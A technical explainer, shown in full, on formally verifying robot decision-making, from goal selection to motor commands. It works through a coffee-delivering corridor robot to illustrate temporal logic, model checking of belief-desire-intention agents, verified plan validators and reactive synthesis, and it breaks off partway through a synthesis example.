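# Formal verification of robot decisions, from the choice of goals to motor commands

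## The levels of a robot's decisions and what verifying one means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, nearly always with a computer's help, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and large software companies use it on critical components. Robots are harder to verify because they make very different kinds of decisions, from what to do next to how fast a wheel should turn, in surroundings that nobody can describe completely. The claim that a robot's every decision is formally verified can therefore mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

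### One robot, three decisions

A wheeled robot is carrying a cup of coffee along an office corridor to the person who asked for it, and its battery is running down. Halfway along, somebody else is standing in the way, talking on the phone.

At the strategic level the robot chooses a goal, here whether to deliver the coffee or recharge first. The choice depends on the battery charge, the open requests and the distances to the recipient and the charger, and it comes up only when one of these changes enough to matter, perhaps a few times an hour. At the tactical level the robot chooses steps or manoeuvres towards the goal, here whether to wait for the person on the phone or to pass. For that it needs a map, the width of the free floor and an estimate of where the person is heading, and it should reconsider about once a second. At the motor level it calculates a speed from range readings, wheel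 sensors and the path it is following, and sends it to the wheels dozens or hundreds of times a second.

Engineers have long built robots in layers like these. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft in which a decision-making program picks the destination and an autopilot flies there. The program becomes active again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. The split matters for verification because the two parts need different methods. A goal-selecting program usually reacts to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery charge has fallen below a threshold, rather than to exact sensor values, and a computer can search through combinations of such facts. The control layer handles speeds and distances, which vary continuously, so it needs mathematical analysis, simulation and physical trials.

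### What fills the levels today

The most readable option is a program that engineers write by hand. *Navigate Through Poses*, from the documentation of the open-source navigation package Nav2, describes a behaviour tree, which arranges tasks and fallbacks in branches. The tree recomputes the path every 3 seconds and retries the whole navigation task six times before reporting failure, which leaves time for a crowd to disperse. An engineer who wants to know why the robot is waiting can find the node responsible.

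Language models now make the higher-level decisions in many research robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of designs. At one end is SayCan, in which a language model scores descriptions of ready-made skills. SayCan weights each score by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state, and the robot executes the skill with the best weighted score. At the other end is Code as Policies, in which the model writes a Python program that calls perception and control functions. The program persists after the model writes it, so people can read, rerun and correct it.

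A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions, with no program in between. Designers often place a slower network above a fast one of this sort. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives typical rates of 7–10 decisions a second for the slow network and 120–200 for the fast one. The humanoid robot maker Figure uses networks throughout. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network interprets scenes and instructions and sequences behaviours, a second turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets 200 times a second, and a third issues actuator commands 1,000 times a second. The third replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure's top network covers most of this report's tactical level and part of its strategic level, and the two lower networks share the motor level.

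Verification depends more on what the layers send each other than on how fast they run. An upper layer can send down words, a path or a point to aim for, all of which a checker can examine. It can also, as in Helix 02, send a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the networks learn in training. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Agentic Robots* that latent vectors carry more information but are opaque to monitoring. If the corridor robot worked this way, a checker between the layers would have no "wait" or "pass" to examine and would have to work with the lowest layer's commands instead.

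Separating the levels can also reduce performance. Qin and colleagues tested the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and a vision-language-action model, π0.5, on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Alone, π0.5 succeeded in 6.91% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 15.56%. When GPT-6 Astra set subgoals and left π0.5 to carry them out, success was 5.83%, but when it could revise each arm movement that π0.5 proposed, success rose to 23.61%. GPT-6 Astra helped when it worked on the movements themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to verify each level separately behind a fixed interface, though the result covers one pair of models in simulation.

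### A relation between three things

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task of verification as

E, M ⊨ P

M is the model, a mathematical description of the robot or the part under study. At the strategic level, it might describe the goal-selecting program and a draining battery, and at the motor level it might be an equation for how the robot brakes. E is the environment assumption, a condition on the world that the guarantee depends on, such as the floor being dry or people in the corridor walking no faster than 1.5 metres a second. P is the specification, a requirement written in a formal language. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The whole line means that every behaviour the model can show, in any surroundings that satisfy E, satisfies P.

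In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe a verification tool that takes the same three inputs and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution that ends in a violation. They also apply the term "formal verification" to any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including best-effort simulations that search for violations. Under that usage, a company could truthfully advertise a formally verified robot without having proved anything about it, so a reader may want to ask which technique the company used.

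The proof applies only while E holds. If a child runs down the corridor at 3 metres a second, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues think this is a much bigger problem for robots than for the circuits and device drivers for which verification became known. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they point out, it may be impossible even to list the variables that an environment model should contain. If the model instead allows every conceivable behaviour, the tool reports so many unrealistic failures that its output is useless. They propose assumptions that the robot can monitor as it works, so that it can at least detect when its guarantee no longer holds. The proof takes both E and P for granted, so, as Wing observes, some other method has to validate them.

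### "Always" and "eventually"

Requirements on a robot usually concern whole stretches of behaviour, and temporal logic is a formal language for these. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it up from atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are true or false at each moment. As the robot moves about, it produces a sequence of sets of true propositions, and a formula picks out the acceptable sequences. The two most useful operators are G, "always" (from "globally"), and F, "eventually" (at some time in the future). With ⇒ for "if … then", the corridor robot could have these requirements:

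- Strategic: G (battery_low ⇒ F charging). Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually charges.
- Tactical: G (waiting ⇒ F moving). Whenever the robot waits, it eventually moves on.
- Motor: G (person_near ⇒ slow). Whenever a person is near, the speed is below a set limit.

No robot can guarantee the tactical requirement by itself, because the person on the phone might never step aside. The usual remedy is to move the assumption into the formula:

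(G F corridor_clear) ⇒ G (waiting ⇒ F moving)

G F means "again and again", so the left-hand side is true if, at every moment, the corridor will be clear at some later time. If the person stays in the corridor forever, the left-hand side is false and the whole formula is true whatever the robot does, so the robot can satisfy its specification without ever delivering the coffee.

"Always" and "eventually" requirements also fail in different ways. One moment of speeding near a person permanently violates the motor requirement. Nothing that happens in a finite time can violate the strategic one, because a robot that has not charged yet might still do so later. To catch a failure to charge, engineers have to add a deadline. They can do this in signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic above, where F with the subscript [0, 600] means "within 600 seconds". Signal temporal logic works on measured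 quantities, so it also gives a margin. If the limit near people is 0.3 metres a second and the robot's top speed there was 0.25, the robot met the requirement by a margin of 0.05 metres a second.

Small slips can change the meaning of a formula. In one of Tumova and colleagues' examples, part of the robot's task is to keep off an epoxy floor. They write that part as ¬G epoxy, where ¬ is "not". By their definitions, this requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some point, so a robot that spent nearly the whole day there would comply. The formula for keeping off is G ¬epoxy. A checker would accept either formula and cannot determine which one the writer meant. It also cannot determine whether the sensors make "person_near" true when a person really is near. Roboticists call this link between symbol and fact grounding.

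### Four methods, and testing

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and looking at the results. It can't cover every case when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Each test on a robot is also expensive, and its outcome can be misjudged. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of robot manipulation outcomes on which the best of thirteen automatic failure detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

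Model checking is an automatic search through all the states that a model or program can reach. Suppose the corridor robot's strategic program depends on whether the battery is low, whether a request is open, which of four places the robot is in and which of three goals it holds. That makes at most 48 states. The tool starts from the initial state, works out every state that could follow under the events the environment assumption allows, and continues until it finds no new states. Because the robot stays within those 48 states however long it runs, a finite search covers unlimited operation. For the charging requirement, the tool looks for a loop in which the battery is low and the robot never charges. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that leads there. Fisher and colleagues search the decision-making program itself. Wherever the program could either receive a perception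 or not, their tool follows both branches. Testing would sample only some of these branches. The weakness of model checking is that the number of states grows quickly, and ten more yes-or-no facts would turn 48 states into up to 49,152.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a derivation. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) writes the aim as ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ, meaning that the property φ can be derived from a logical description ψ_S of the system. For example, a robot that brakes from speed v with a deceleration of at least a travels at most v²/2a before it stops. If the controller allows only speeds for which v² ≤ 2ad, where d is the distance to a person who is standing still, the robot stops within d. A few lines of algebra prove this for every speed and distance, which no series of tests could do. Proof assistants such as Lean check each step of a derivation mechanically, but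 people often have to supply the key ideas. A failed attempt at a proof also leaves open whether the property holds, where a model checker would usually have produced a counterexample.

Synthesis generates a system rather than checking an existing one. *Sciduction* (2012) formulates the task as starting from a specification and a model of the environment, and generating a system that satisfies the specification when it operates in that environment. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard procedure for a robot whose moves have predictable results. The tool translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the sequence of events and tracks what remains to be fulfilled. It combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves, then searches for a path into a loop that the robot can repeat forever while meeting the requirement. When people in the corridor can also act, the search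 becomes a game, and the tool looks for a strategy that meets the requirement whatever they do. If the basic search finds no such loop, no plan exists in that model, which tests could never establish. However, any mistake in the specification carries over to the result. Given ¬G epoxy, for example, the tool may well build a robot that drives across the epoxy.

Run-time checking happens while the robot works. A monitor reads sensor values or messages as they arrive and compares them with the specification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a monitor from an industrial robotics competition that tracked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. A shield also intervenes, replacing any proposed action that fails a safety check. Unlike testing, which ends before the robot goes to work, monitoring covers every real execution,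 including those that nobody foresaw. It needs no model of how the decision was made, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But a monitor checks only the current execution, and its warning can come too late, for example when a robot moving at full speed is ten centimetres from a person.

### Verifying a decision-maker and verifying a decision

Two claims hide in the phrase "verified decisions". One is about a decision-making program: in every state it can reach, what it chooses meets the specification. The other is about a single choice, which somebody or something checked before the robot carried it out. Write π(s) for the program's choice in state s. The claim about the program is then

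for every reachable state s, P holds of s and π(s)

and the claim about the single choice is

P holds of the present state s₀ and the proposed action a

Model checking the corridor robot's goal-selecting program supports the first formula. If the check succeeds, it covers today's choice between coffee and charger and all later ones, provided that the robot runs the program that was checked and the environment satisfies E. It covers only the choice of goals. Fisher and colleagues state the same limit for their guarantees, which concern the system's decisions, given what the program believes about its surroundings, and not the effects of those decisions.

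Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, work on the second formula. Before the robot moves, their system checks one proposed motion against written constraints on the goal, the physics and the robot's own limits. The present state is never known exactly, so the checker computes with intervals, and a motion passes only if it meets the constraints for every object position consistent with the camera data. A motion that passes receives a certificate, which is checkable evidence that it meets its specification under stated assumptions. The proposal can come from any source, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Fan and colleagues note that the certificate does not establish that the true scene lies within the intervals, that the robot follows its commands accurately, that the constraints hold between the checked points of the motion, or that contact with the object follows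 the assumed physical laws.

Checking every decision in turn can verify the decision-maker for "always" requirements, but only if each check looks far enough ahead. A command to roll on at one metre a second for the next tenth of a second may be safe while it runs but leave the robot too close to a wall to brake, so that every later command fails. The check therefore has to show that a safe option will remain after the command, for instance that the robot can still stop. For "eventually" requirements, checking decisions one by one is not enough, because a checker that rejects every proposal keeps the corridor robot safe but also prevents it from ever delivering the coffee.

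The meaning of a certificate also depends on which level of decision it covers. A certificate for the robot's motion past the person on the phone is not evidence that passing was better than waiting, or that the robot should have been in the corridor with so little charge.

### What the different kinds of evidence are evidence of

A proof completed before deployment covers every behaviour in a model of the robot. Checks made while the robot runs provide evidence about those particular runs, which extends to future runs only if there is also a proof that the checking component intervenes correctly and in time. In controlled experiments, researchers run the same tasks with and without a checker to find out whether checking makes failures less frequent. These experiments also reveal plans that passed the check but still failed.

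Studies of whole robots test the connections between levels and how well the model matches the machine. The workshop participants describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and combined proofs about the code with run-time monitors. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Tests on physical hardware then exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Records of deployed systems can show which assumptions failed in ordinary use, but these records are uneven because nobody reports every failure. Mathematical results on limits, such as proofs that no algorithm can decide certain questions, are evidence of what any future tool could do.

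No one has a settled way to combine these results. The workshop participants list this among their field's open problems. They ask whether a model-checking result and a test result deserve different degrees of confidence, whether the combined confidence can be quantified, and whether two techniques applied to two parts of one robot verify the same property.

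## Checking every choice a goal-selecting program can make

The strategic level is the easiest of the three to check exhaustively, provided that engineers write the goal-selecting program with explicit rules. Such a program is usually a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the facts it has stored, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now and the steps it has adopted to achieve them. In this technical sense, "the robot believes that its battery is low" means only that the entry battery_low is in a list, and the entry may be wrong.

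### Four rules and one reasoning cycle

Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents, has rules of the form trigger : guard ← body. The trigger is an event, the guard is a condition on the beliefs, and the body is a list of steps. A plus sign adds something, a minus sign removes it, and an exclamation mark shows that it is a goal. In a slightly simplified notation, the corridor robot could have this program:

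1. +request : not battery_low ← +!deliver
2. +battery_low : true ← −!deliver, +!recharge
3. +!deliver : true ← go_to(recipient), hand_over, −request
4. +!recharge : true ← go_to(charger), dock

Suppose the robot is on its way with the coffee. Its beliefs include request, and its one intention holds the remaining steps of rule 3. The program now goes through its reasoning cycle. It reads the perceptions and, because the battery monitor has just raised its signal, adds battery_low to the beliefs. It then checks for messages and finds none. Next it selects an intention to work on, here a new one created by the change of belief, and looks for a rule whose trigger and guard both match. Only rule 2 does. The program copies the steps of rule 2 into the intention and executes the first, which drops the delivery goal and the remaining steps of rule 3. In the next cycle it adopts the goal of recharging,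 which triggers rule 4, and soon afterwards it sends go_to(charger) to the navigation software, which does all the driving.

### Trying every input

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for checking programs like this one. The method starts with a list of every perception the program can receive. For the corridor robot, these are request and battery_low. A test environment then replaces the sensors and supplies a random selection of these perceptions whenever the program acts. The model checker, AJPF, runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can save a state and return to it, so it can follow every possible outcome of each random choice. The corridor robot has four possible outcomes each time, since it can receive neither perception, either one alone, or both.

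This is called program model checking because AJPF explores the program the robot will run. Ordinary model checking explores a model of the program, and someone then has to make sure the model matches the code.

One sensible requirement for the corridor robot is that every request it believes to be open eventually closes. With B for "the program believes", that is

G (B request ⇒ F ¬B request)

The four rules violate the requirement. In one execution, the battery runs low halfway down the corridor, and the robot recharges and stays at the charger forever. It still believes request, but rule 1 applies only when a request is new. An engineer could add a fifth rule, −battery_low : request ← +!deliver, which resumes the delivery when the low-battery signal goes off. The requirement would still fail, because AJPF also checks an execution in which the signal comes back every time the robot sets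 out. No rule can prevent this, so the engineer has to add an environment assumption, for instance that the signal eventually stays off, and check the requirement again under it.

### From facts to beliefs

A conventional safety requirement has the form G ¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. To prove it for a robot, the checker needs a model of everything that could make "bad" true, including the floor, the motors and the people nearby. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

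G B ¬bad

which they paraphrase as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". In the same way, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good happens". Fisher, Dennis and Webster add a rule for intentions in *Verifying autonomous systems*: if the program believes that achieving a goal would eventually lead to something bad, it never intends that goal.

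An exhaustive check is feasible because beliefs and intentions are data inside the program, so the checker needs only a list of possible perceptions and no model of the world. The checker tries these perceptions in every combination, so if the list is complete, the result holds however the world behaves. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only the program's decisions and not their effects.

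The formula and its paraphrase differ slightly, in a way that can matter. A robot with no battery gauge never believes that its battery is flat, so it satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires it to believe that the battery is not flat. Such a requirement is safer if it ties an action to a positive belief, because missing information then blocks the action.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cars

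Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three systems. In the simplest, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

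Neither result shows that the robot will find anyone. Proving that required three assumptions about the environment: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square, its beliefs about its own position are correct, and the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then derived that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, since the two could keep missing each other. One cannot prove that a second robot, which lifts rubble, will eventually believe the person is free, because the rubble might never clear. AJPF did verify that once this robot believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

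The satellite program is a better test because its engineers did not write it with verification in mind. It keeps a satellite in formation in low Earth orbit, where a ground station has contact for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. Each of three thrusters has two fuel lines, and the program can switch lines if one bursts. A separate component translates measurements such as fuel pressure into beliefs such as "the x thruster is broken", and Dennis and colleagues could get the list of perceptions from that component's code.

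That list was already too long for a full check. It contains eight possible reports of position and three of a broken thruster. If each can be present or absent, those eleven alone give 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations every time the program acts. Dennis and colleagues therefore allowed only some perceptions in each check and stated which ones. These are some of their results, obtained on a laptop:

| Program and allowed events | Property verified | States | Time |
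|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, x thruster may fail | The same, assuming that repairs work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, no failures | It eventually believes that the four have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
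| The same leader, changing formations | Whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each state combines a state of the program with a record of how far the property has been fulfilled, so the counts depend on the property as well as on the perceptions. The growth from 33 to 16,609 states comes from a program that controls only three thrusters. The run times don't follow the state counts closely, because some states require much more logical inference than others. Dennis and colleagues call the technology very slow.

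The result for a failing x thruster also depends on four assumptions about the environment: that the program always receives a route it requests, that following a route eventually leads it to believe it is in position, that switching fuel lines eventually clears the fault, and that no fault is beyond repair. The same result was also intended for all three thrusters, but the automaton was too large to construct in a reasonable time.

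Still, the check found mistakes that testing had missed. The engineers had already run the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" that inserted hardware failures, and on physical test satellites that people could push off course by hand. Model checking showed that the program lacked rules for some rapid changes, for example when a thruster breaks after the satellite has already abandoned its manoeuvre. *Verifying autonomous systems* reports that an order to move elsewhere could also leave a satellite trying to reach two positions at once if it arrived at the wrong moment. The corridor robot's fifth rule has the same weakness. If the low-battery signal flickers off on the way to the charger, the robot acquires the delivery goal while it still has the recharging goal. Gwendolen by default then executes one step of each intention in turn.

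For the cars, other researchers had already proved, with a mathematical model of traffic, that cars which accelerate only at a safe distance do not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a program that also tries to reach the speed limit and follows British rules on lanes and overtaking. They then verified

G (accelerate ⇒ B safe)

and similar properties for changing lanes. The check covered even contradictory inputs, such as a driver who is reported to be braking and accelerating at once. It showed that the added goals never make the program break the rule on which the collision proof depends. Whether "safe" is calculated correctly remains an assumption. For the rescue robots and the cars, they give no state counts or run times.

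### Proving that a program follows a ranking of principles

Fisher and colleagues also checked a program for an unmanned aircraft against three of the British Rules of the Air, one of which requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on. In an emergency, such as when the other aircraft turns the same way, the program has to break the rules, and some of its options are worse than others.

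In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that their agent then chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. Their 2013 paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the mechanism. The program follows its ordinary rules as long as they work. When none applies or all have failed, it requests alternatives from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the principles it might violate, and the program compares the labels using a fixed ranking. A plan is better if its worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, the program compares how many there are, and then moves down the ranking.

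In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Hitting a manned aircraft is a rank 4 violation, the most serious, while hitting a person is rank 3, hitting airport equipment is rank 2 and damaging itself is rank 1. Whether it turns left or right, the aircraft risks damaging itself, but it also risks hitting airport equipment on the left and a person on the right. Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The program turns left into the runway lights because the worst violation it risks there is rank 2.

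The verification used a different scenario, in which an intruder aircraft keeps matching the evasive turns. AJPF tried every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violates a principle, every plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Checking each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

The ranking itself is an assumption. Dennis and colleagues propose a general order in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property, but in their runway scenario damaging property is worse than damaging the aircraft. The program listing for that scenario also numbers the four principles in the opposite order from the text. This is probably a slip, but under the rule in the text, an aircraft using those numbers would head straight for the manned aircraft. A proof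 that the program follows its ranking would succeed with either numbering.

Dennis and Fisher describe a subtler failure in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which, among other conditions, a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. The designers gave lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of 10. When there was a fire in the dark, the house would not evacuate. People needed light to find their way out, so the plan used a bad consequence, the lights being on, as a means to their safety. The reasoning followed the principle correctly, and the designers could not agree on how to repair the system. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve such a system's values, because many of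 them would have missed this consequence. They recommend also checking specific scenarios with a known right answer, such as "in a fire, the house always evacuates".

### A robot with false beliefs can pass

Suppose the corridor robot's battery gauge sticks at full. The robot never believes that its battery is low, so it makes every choice its rules prescribe and still runs out of power in the corridor with the coffee. All its belief-based proofs remain valid. This looks like a serious defect in the method to anyone who wants a robot that doesn't strand itself.

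Fisher and colleagues reply that the proof settles who or what was responsible. If a verified program does something dangerous, they call it "innocent" because it did not knowingly choose the danger, and the fault must lie in its beliefs. They argue that people judge one another in much the same way, and count a pilot's conduct as safe if the pilot considered all the available information and competently made the safest choice. Aircraft certification usually assumes that pilots mean well, whereas engineers can verify the corresponding property of a program. Other methods must assess how accurate the program's beliefs are.

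This answer is useful to an accident investigator, who can go straight to the sensors and the code that interprets them. It is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to buy the robot, because it leaves aside what may be the harder question. The comparison with pilots also makes the program seem more capable than it is. A competent pilot may notice that a gauge has not moved for three hours, but a program with five rules accepts the reading unless somebody has written a rule for that case.

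Dinh and Holvoet's *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* includes the monitors in the check. Monitors are the code that turns measurements into beliefs, for example by classing a battery level as ok, low or critical. The checker can then find mistakes in the thresholds between these classes. Engineers can also state their assumptions in terms of distances and altitudes, which are closer to the physical world than beliefs are.

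Dinh and Holvoet's example, a drone that inspects electricity pylons, has eleven inputs and sixteen monitored variables. They verified that it lands only at its landing site, flies only after a person has started the mission, and eventually visits all its inspection points. Each check took a few seconds. They used the counterexamples, which exposed situations they had not thought of, to work out which assumptions each property needs.

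Some of those assumptions are strong. One is that the drone's altitude falls to zero only when it carries out its landing action, which excludes a crash. Another is that its distance from the landing site changes only when it carries out a movement action, which excludes drifting in the wind. So the proof that the drone always lands in the right place applies only to flights without crashes or drift. But the assumptions are written down, so a reader can object to them more easily than if they were hidden in a simulator's code.

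### When a language model proposes the goal

These checks need a finite list of inputs and a program whose states a computer can enumerate. A large language model that reads free text provides neither, so none of the checks can be run on it directly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a trade-off between programs with explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned programs, which usually handle large problems better. It adds that reliability is still a challenge for systems that combine the two.

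One response is to keep the final decision in a rule-based program. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommended this for all of a robot's executive decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows the recommendation with a Gwendolen program, which AJPF can check before deployment without slowing the robot.

A language model can still contribute if its proposals enter such a program as perceptions. If it has to pick from a fixed list of goals, much as SayCan's model scores a fixed list of skills, the corridor robot could have the rule

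+proposed(deliver) : not battery_low ← +!deliver

AJPF would then try every proposal at every moment, including absurd ones, so the result would hold no matter which model made the proposals or how badly it reasoned. The work on ethical choices already has this structure. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the verified agent ranks plans from a planning system that is hard to verify. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a later experiment in which the checker gave a rule-based governor every possible comparison between two or three proposed tasks, regardless of which component might have proposed them.

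If there are too many possible goals to list, engineers can check one decision at a time instead. Yang and Holvoet (2022) outline this approach in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* for agents written in the GOAL language. Before deployment, their tool generates every state the agents can reach. While the robot runs, a related component uses live sensor data to generate only the next state and checks it for safety. This avoids generating an unmanageable number of states, but it can't verify properties of whole executions, such as that every request eventually closes.

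Other researchers want to apply formal checks earlier. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, with configurable priorities for resolving conflicts. Somebody would still have to choose those priorities, as with the aircraft.

The proof for a verified filter covers the filter's decisions but not the quality of the language model's proposals. The protection it offers also depends on where the filter's other beliefs come from. If battery_low comes from the gauge, the filter can reject the language model's mistaken proposal to deliver the coffee first. If the language model also reads the gauge and reports the result, one mistake can produce both the bad proposal and the false belief that lets it through.

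## Plans built from, or checked against, a logical specification

Once the corridor robot has chosen to deliver the coffee, it needs a sequence of steps for doing so. At this tactical level, a checker can test a finished plan against a logical specification, whoever or whatever proposed the plan, or a synthesis tool can construct the robot's behaviour from the specification.

### Checking four steps by hand

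A symbolic plan is a sequence of named actions, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define exactly when such a plan is valid. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the action starts, and an effect, which deletes some facts and adds others. The action turns a state s into

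s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

A plan is valid if every action's precondition is true in the state where that action starts and the goal is true in the final state.

Suppose the robot and the cup are both in the kitchen, the gripper is empty, and the goal is "cup delivered". This is a four-step plan:

| Step | Precondition | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the cup | robot in kitchen, cup in kitchen, gripper empty | cup in kitchen, gripper empty | holding cup | robot in kitchen, holding cup |
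| 2. Go to the corridor | robot in kitchen | robot in kitchen | robot in corridor | robot in corridor, holding cup |
| 3. Enter the office | robot in corridor | robot in corridor | robot in office | robot in office, holding cup |
| 4. Hand over the cup | robot in office, holding cup | holding cup | gripper empty, cup delivered | robot in office, gripper empty, cup delivered |

Each precondition appears in the state left by the previous step, and the last state contains the goal, so the plan is valid. If the first two steps were swapped, a validator would reject the plan because the robot would be in the corridor when it tried to pick up the cup.

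Now suppose the office door is closed. The engineer who wrote the action model forgot about doors, so step 3 has no precondition about them. The validator makes the same calculation as before and accepts the plan, but the closed door stops the robot from delivering the coffee. If "office door open" had been a precondition of step 3, the validator would have rejected the plan, because that fact is missing from the state and therefore counts as false.

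A wrong effect causes a similar problem. Step 1 adds "holding cup" even if the cup slips out of the gripper. In the doctoral thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) treats whether the robot's actions produced the intended effects as a separate question. One system in the thesis learns skills that predict their symbolic effects while generating the motion, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan after a failure.

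### Proving the checker correct

A planner searches a huge number of action sequences with heavily optimised code, whereas a validator checks one sequence in a single pass. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) argue in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that the validator, being simpler, is easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes.

Abdulaziz and Lammich found faults in both of the plan validators they examined. VAL, which most planning competitions use, accepted some incorrect plans and crashed on some correct ones. INVAL, which was designed to follow the definition of the planning language closely, never finished checking some correct plans.

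Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote the definition of a valid plan in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, though the three don't support quite the same features. They then wrote a faster validator and proved that it always agrees with the definition. To trust the validator, one only has to read the definition and trust Isabelle. To catch mistakes in the definition, they proved some expected consequences, for example that a well-formed plan never produces a state with undeclared objects. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) contains these proofs and a verified checker for a second planning language.

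None of this helps with the forgotten door. The proof covers only how the validator handles its input, which includes the action model, so it doesn't show that the model is correct.

Real actions also take time and overlap, which makes validity harder to define. Abdulaziz and Koller split each action into a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between, such as a lift's door staying closed while the lift moves. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note that a careless definition lets two robots hold the same block if they start to pick it up at the same instant. Their definition forbids two actions from starting or ending at the same moment if one changes a fact that the other needs or changes.

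Wang and Abdulaziz mainly address planners that report that no plan exists. A validator can check a plan by replaying it, but when the planner returns none, there is nothing to replay, and evidence that no plan exists can be exponentially long. They translate the planning problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and use a model checker to search them. A verified checker then examines the certificate that the model checker produces. They also proved the translation correct, since a certificate about the wrong automata would be worthless. If the corridor robot reported that it could not reach the office, such a certificate would rule out a bug in the planner, but the map could still be wrong.

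### A game in the corridor

When somebody is standing in a robot's way, the right step depends on what that person does next, so a fixed list of steps is of little use. Reactive synthesis treats the environment as an opponent in a game and gives the robot a move for every situation that can arise. In the game described in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), the environment moves first in each round, and the robot senses the result before making its own move. A position is winning if the robot can meet its specification from there whatever the environment does.

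Suppose the corridor is three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3, with a side room S off cell 2. The recipient is in cell 3. The robot starts in cell 1 with the cup, and the person on the phone starts in cell 2. In each round, this person stays put or moves between cell 2 and S, but never steps into the robot's cell. The robot then stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. The guarantee is that the robot eventually delivers the cup and never enters an occupied cell.

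If (1, 2) means that the robot is in cell 1 and the person in cell 2, the possible positions are (1, 2), (1, S), (2, S), (3, 2) and (3, S). The computation starts from the goal and works backwards:

1. (3, 2) and (3, S) are winning, because the robot has arrived.
2. (2, S) is winning. The person cannot enter cell 2 while the robot is there, so the robot can move on to cell 3.
3. No other position is winning. From (1, 2) the person can stay where they are, and from (1, S) they can step back into cell 2 before the robot moves. The robot has to wait in both cases, possibly forever.

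The game starts at (1, 2), so no strategy guarantees the delivery. The engineer now adds the assumption that the person eventually moves. Read literally, that would be true of somebody who shuffles about within cell 2, so the formula has to name the side room: G F person_in_S, meaning that the person is in S again and again. The robot can then afford to wait in a position if waiting there forever would violate the assumption and every way out leads to a winning position. The computation continues:

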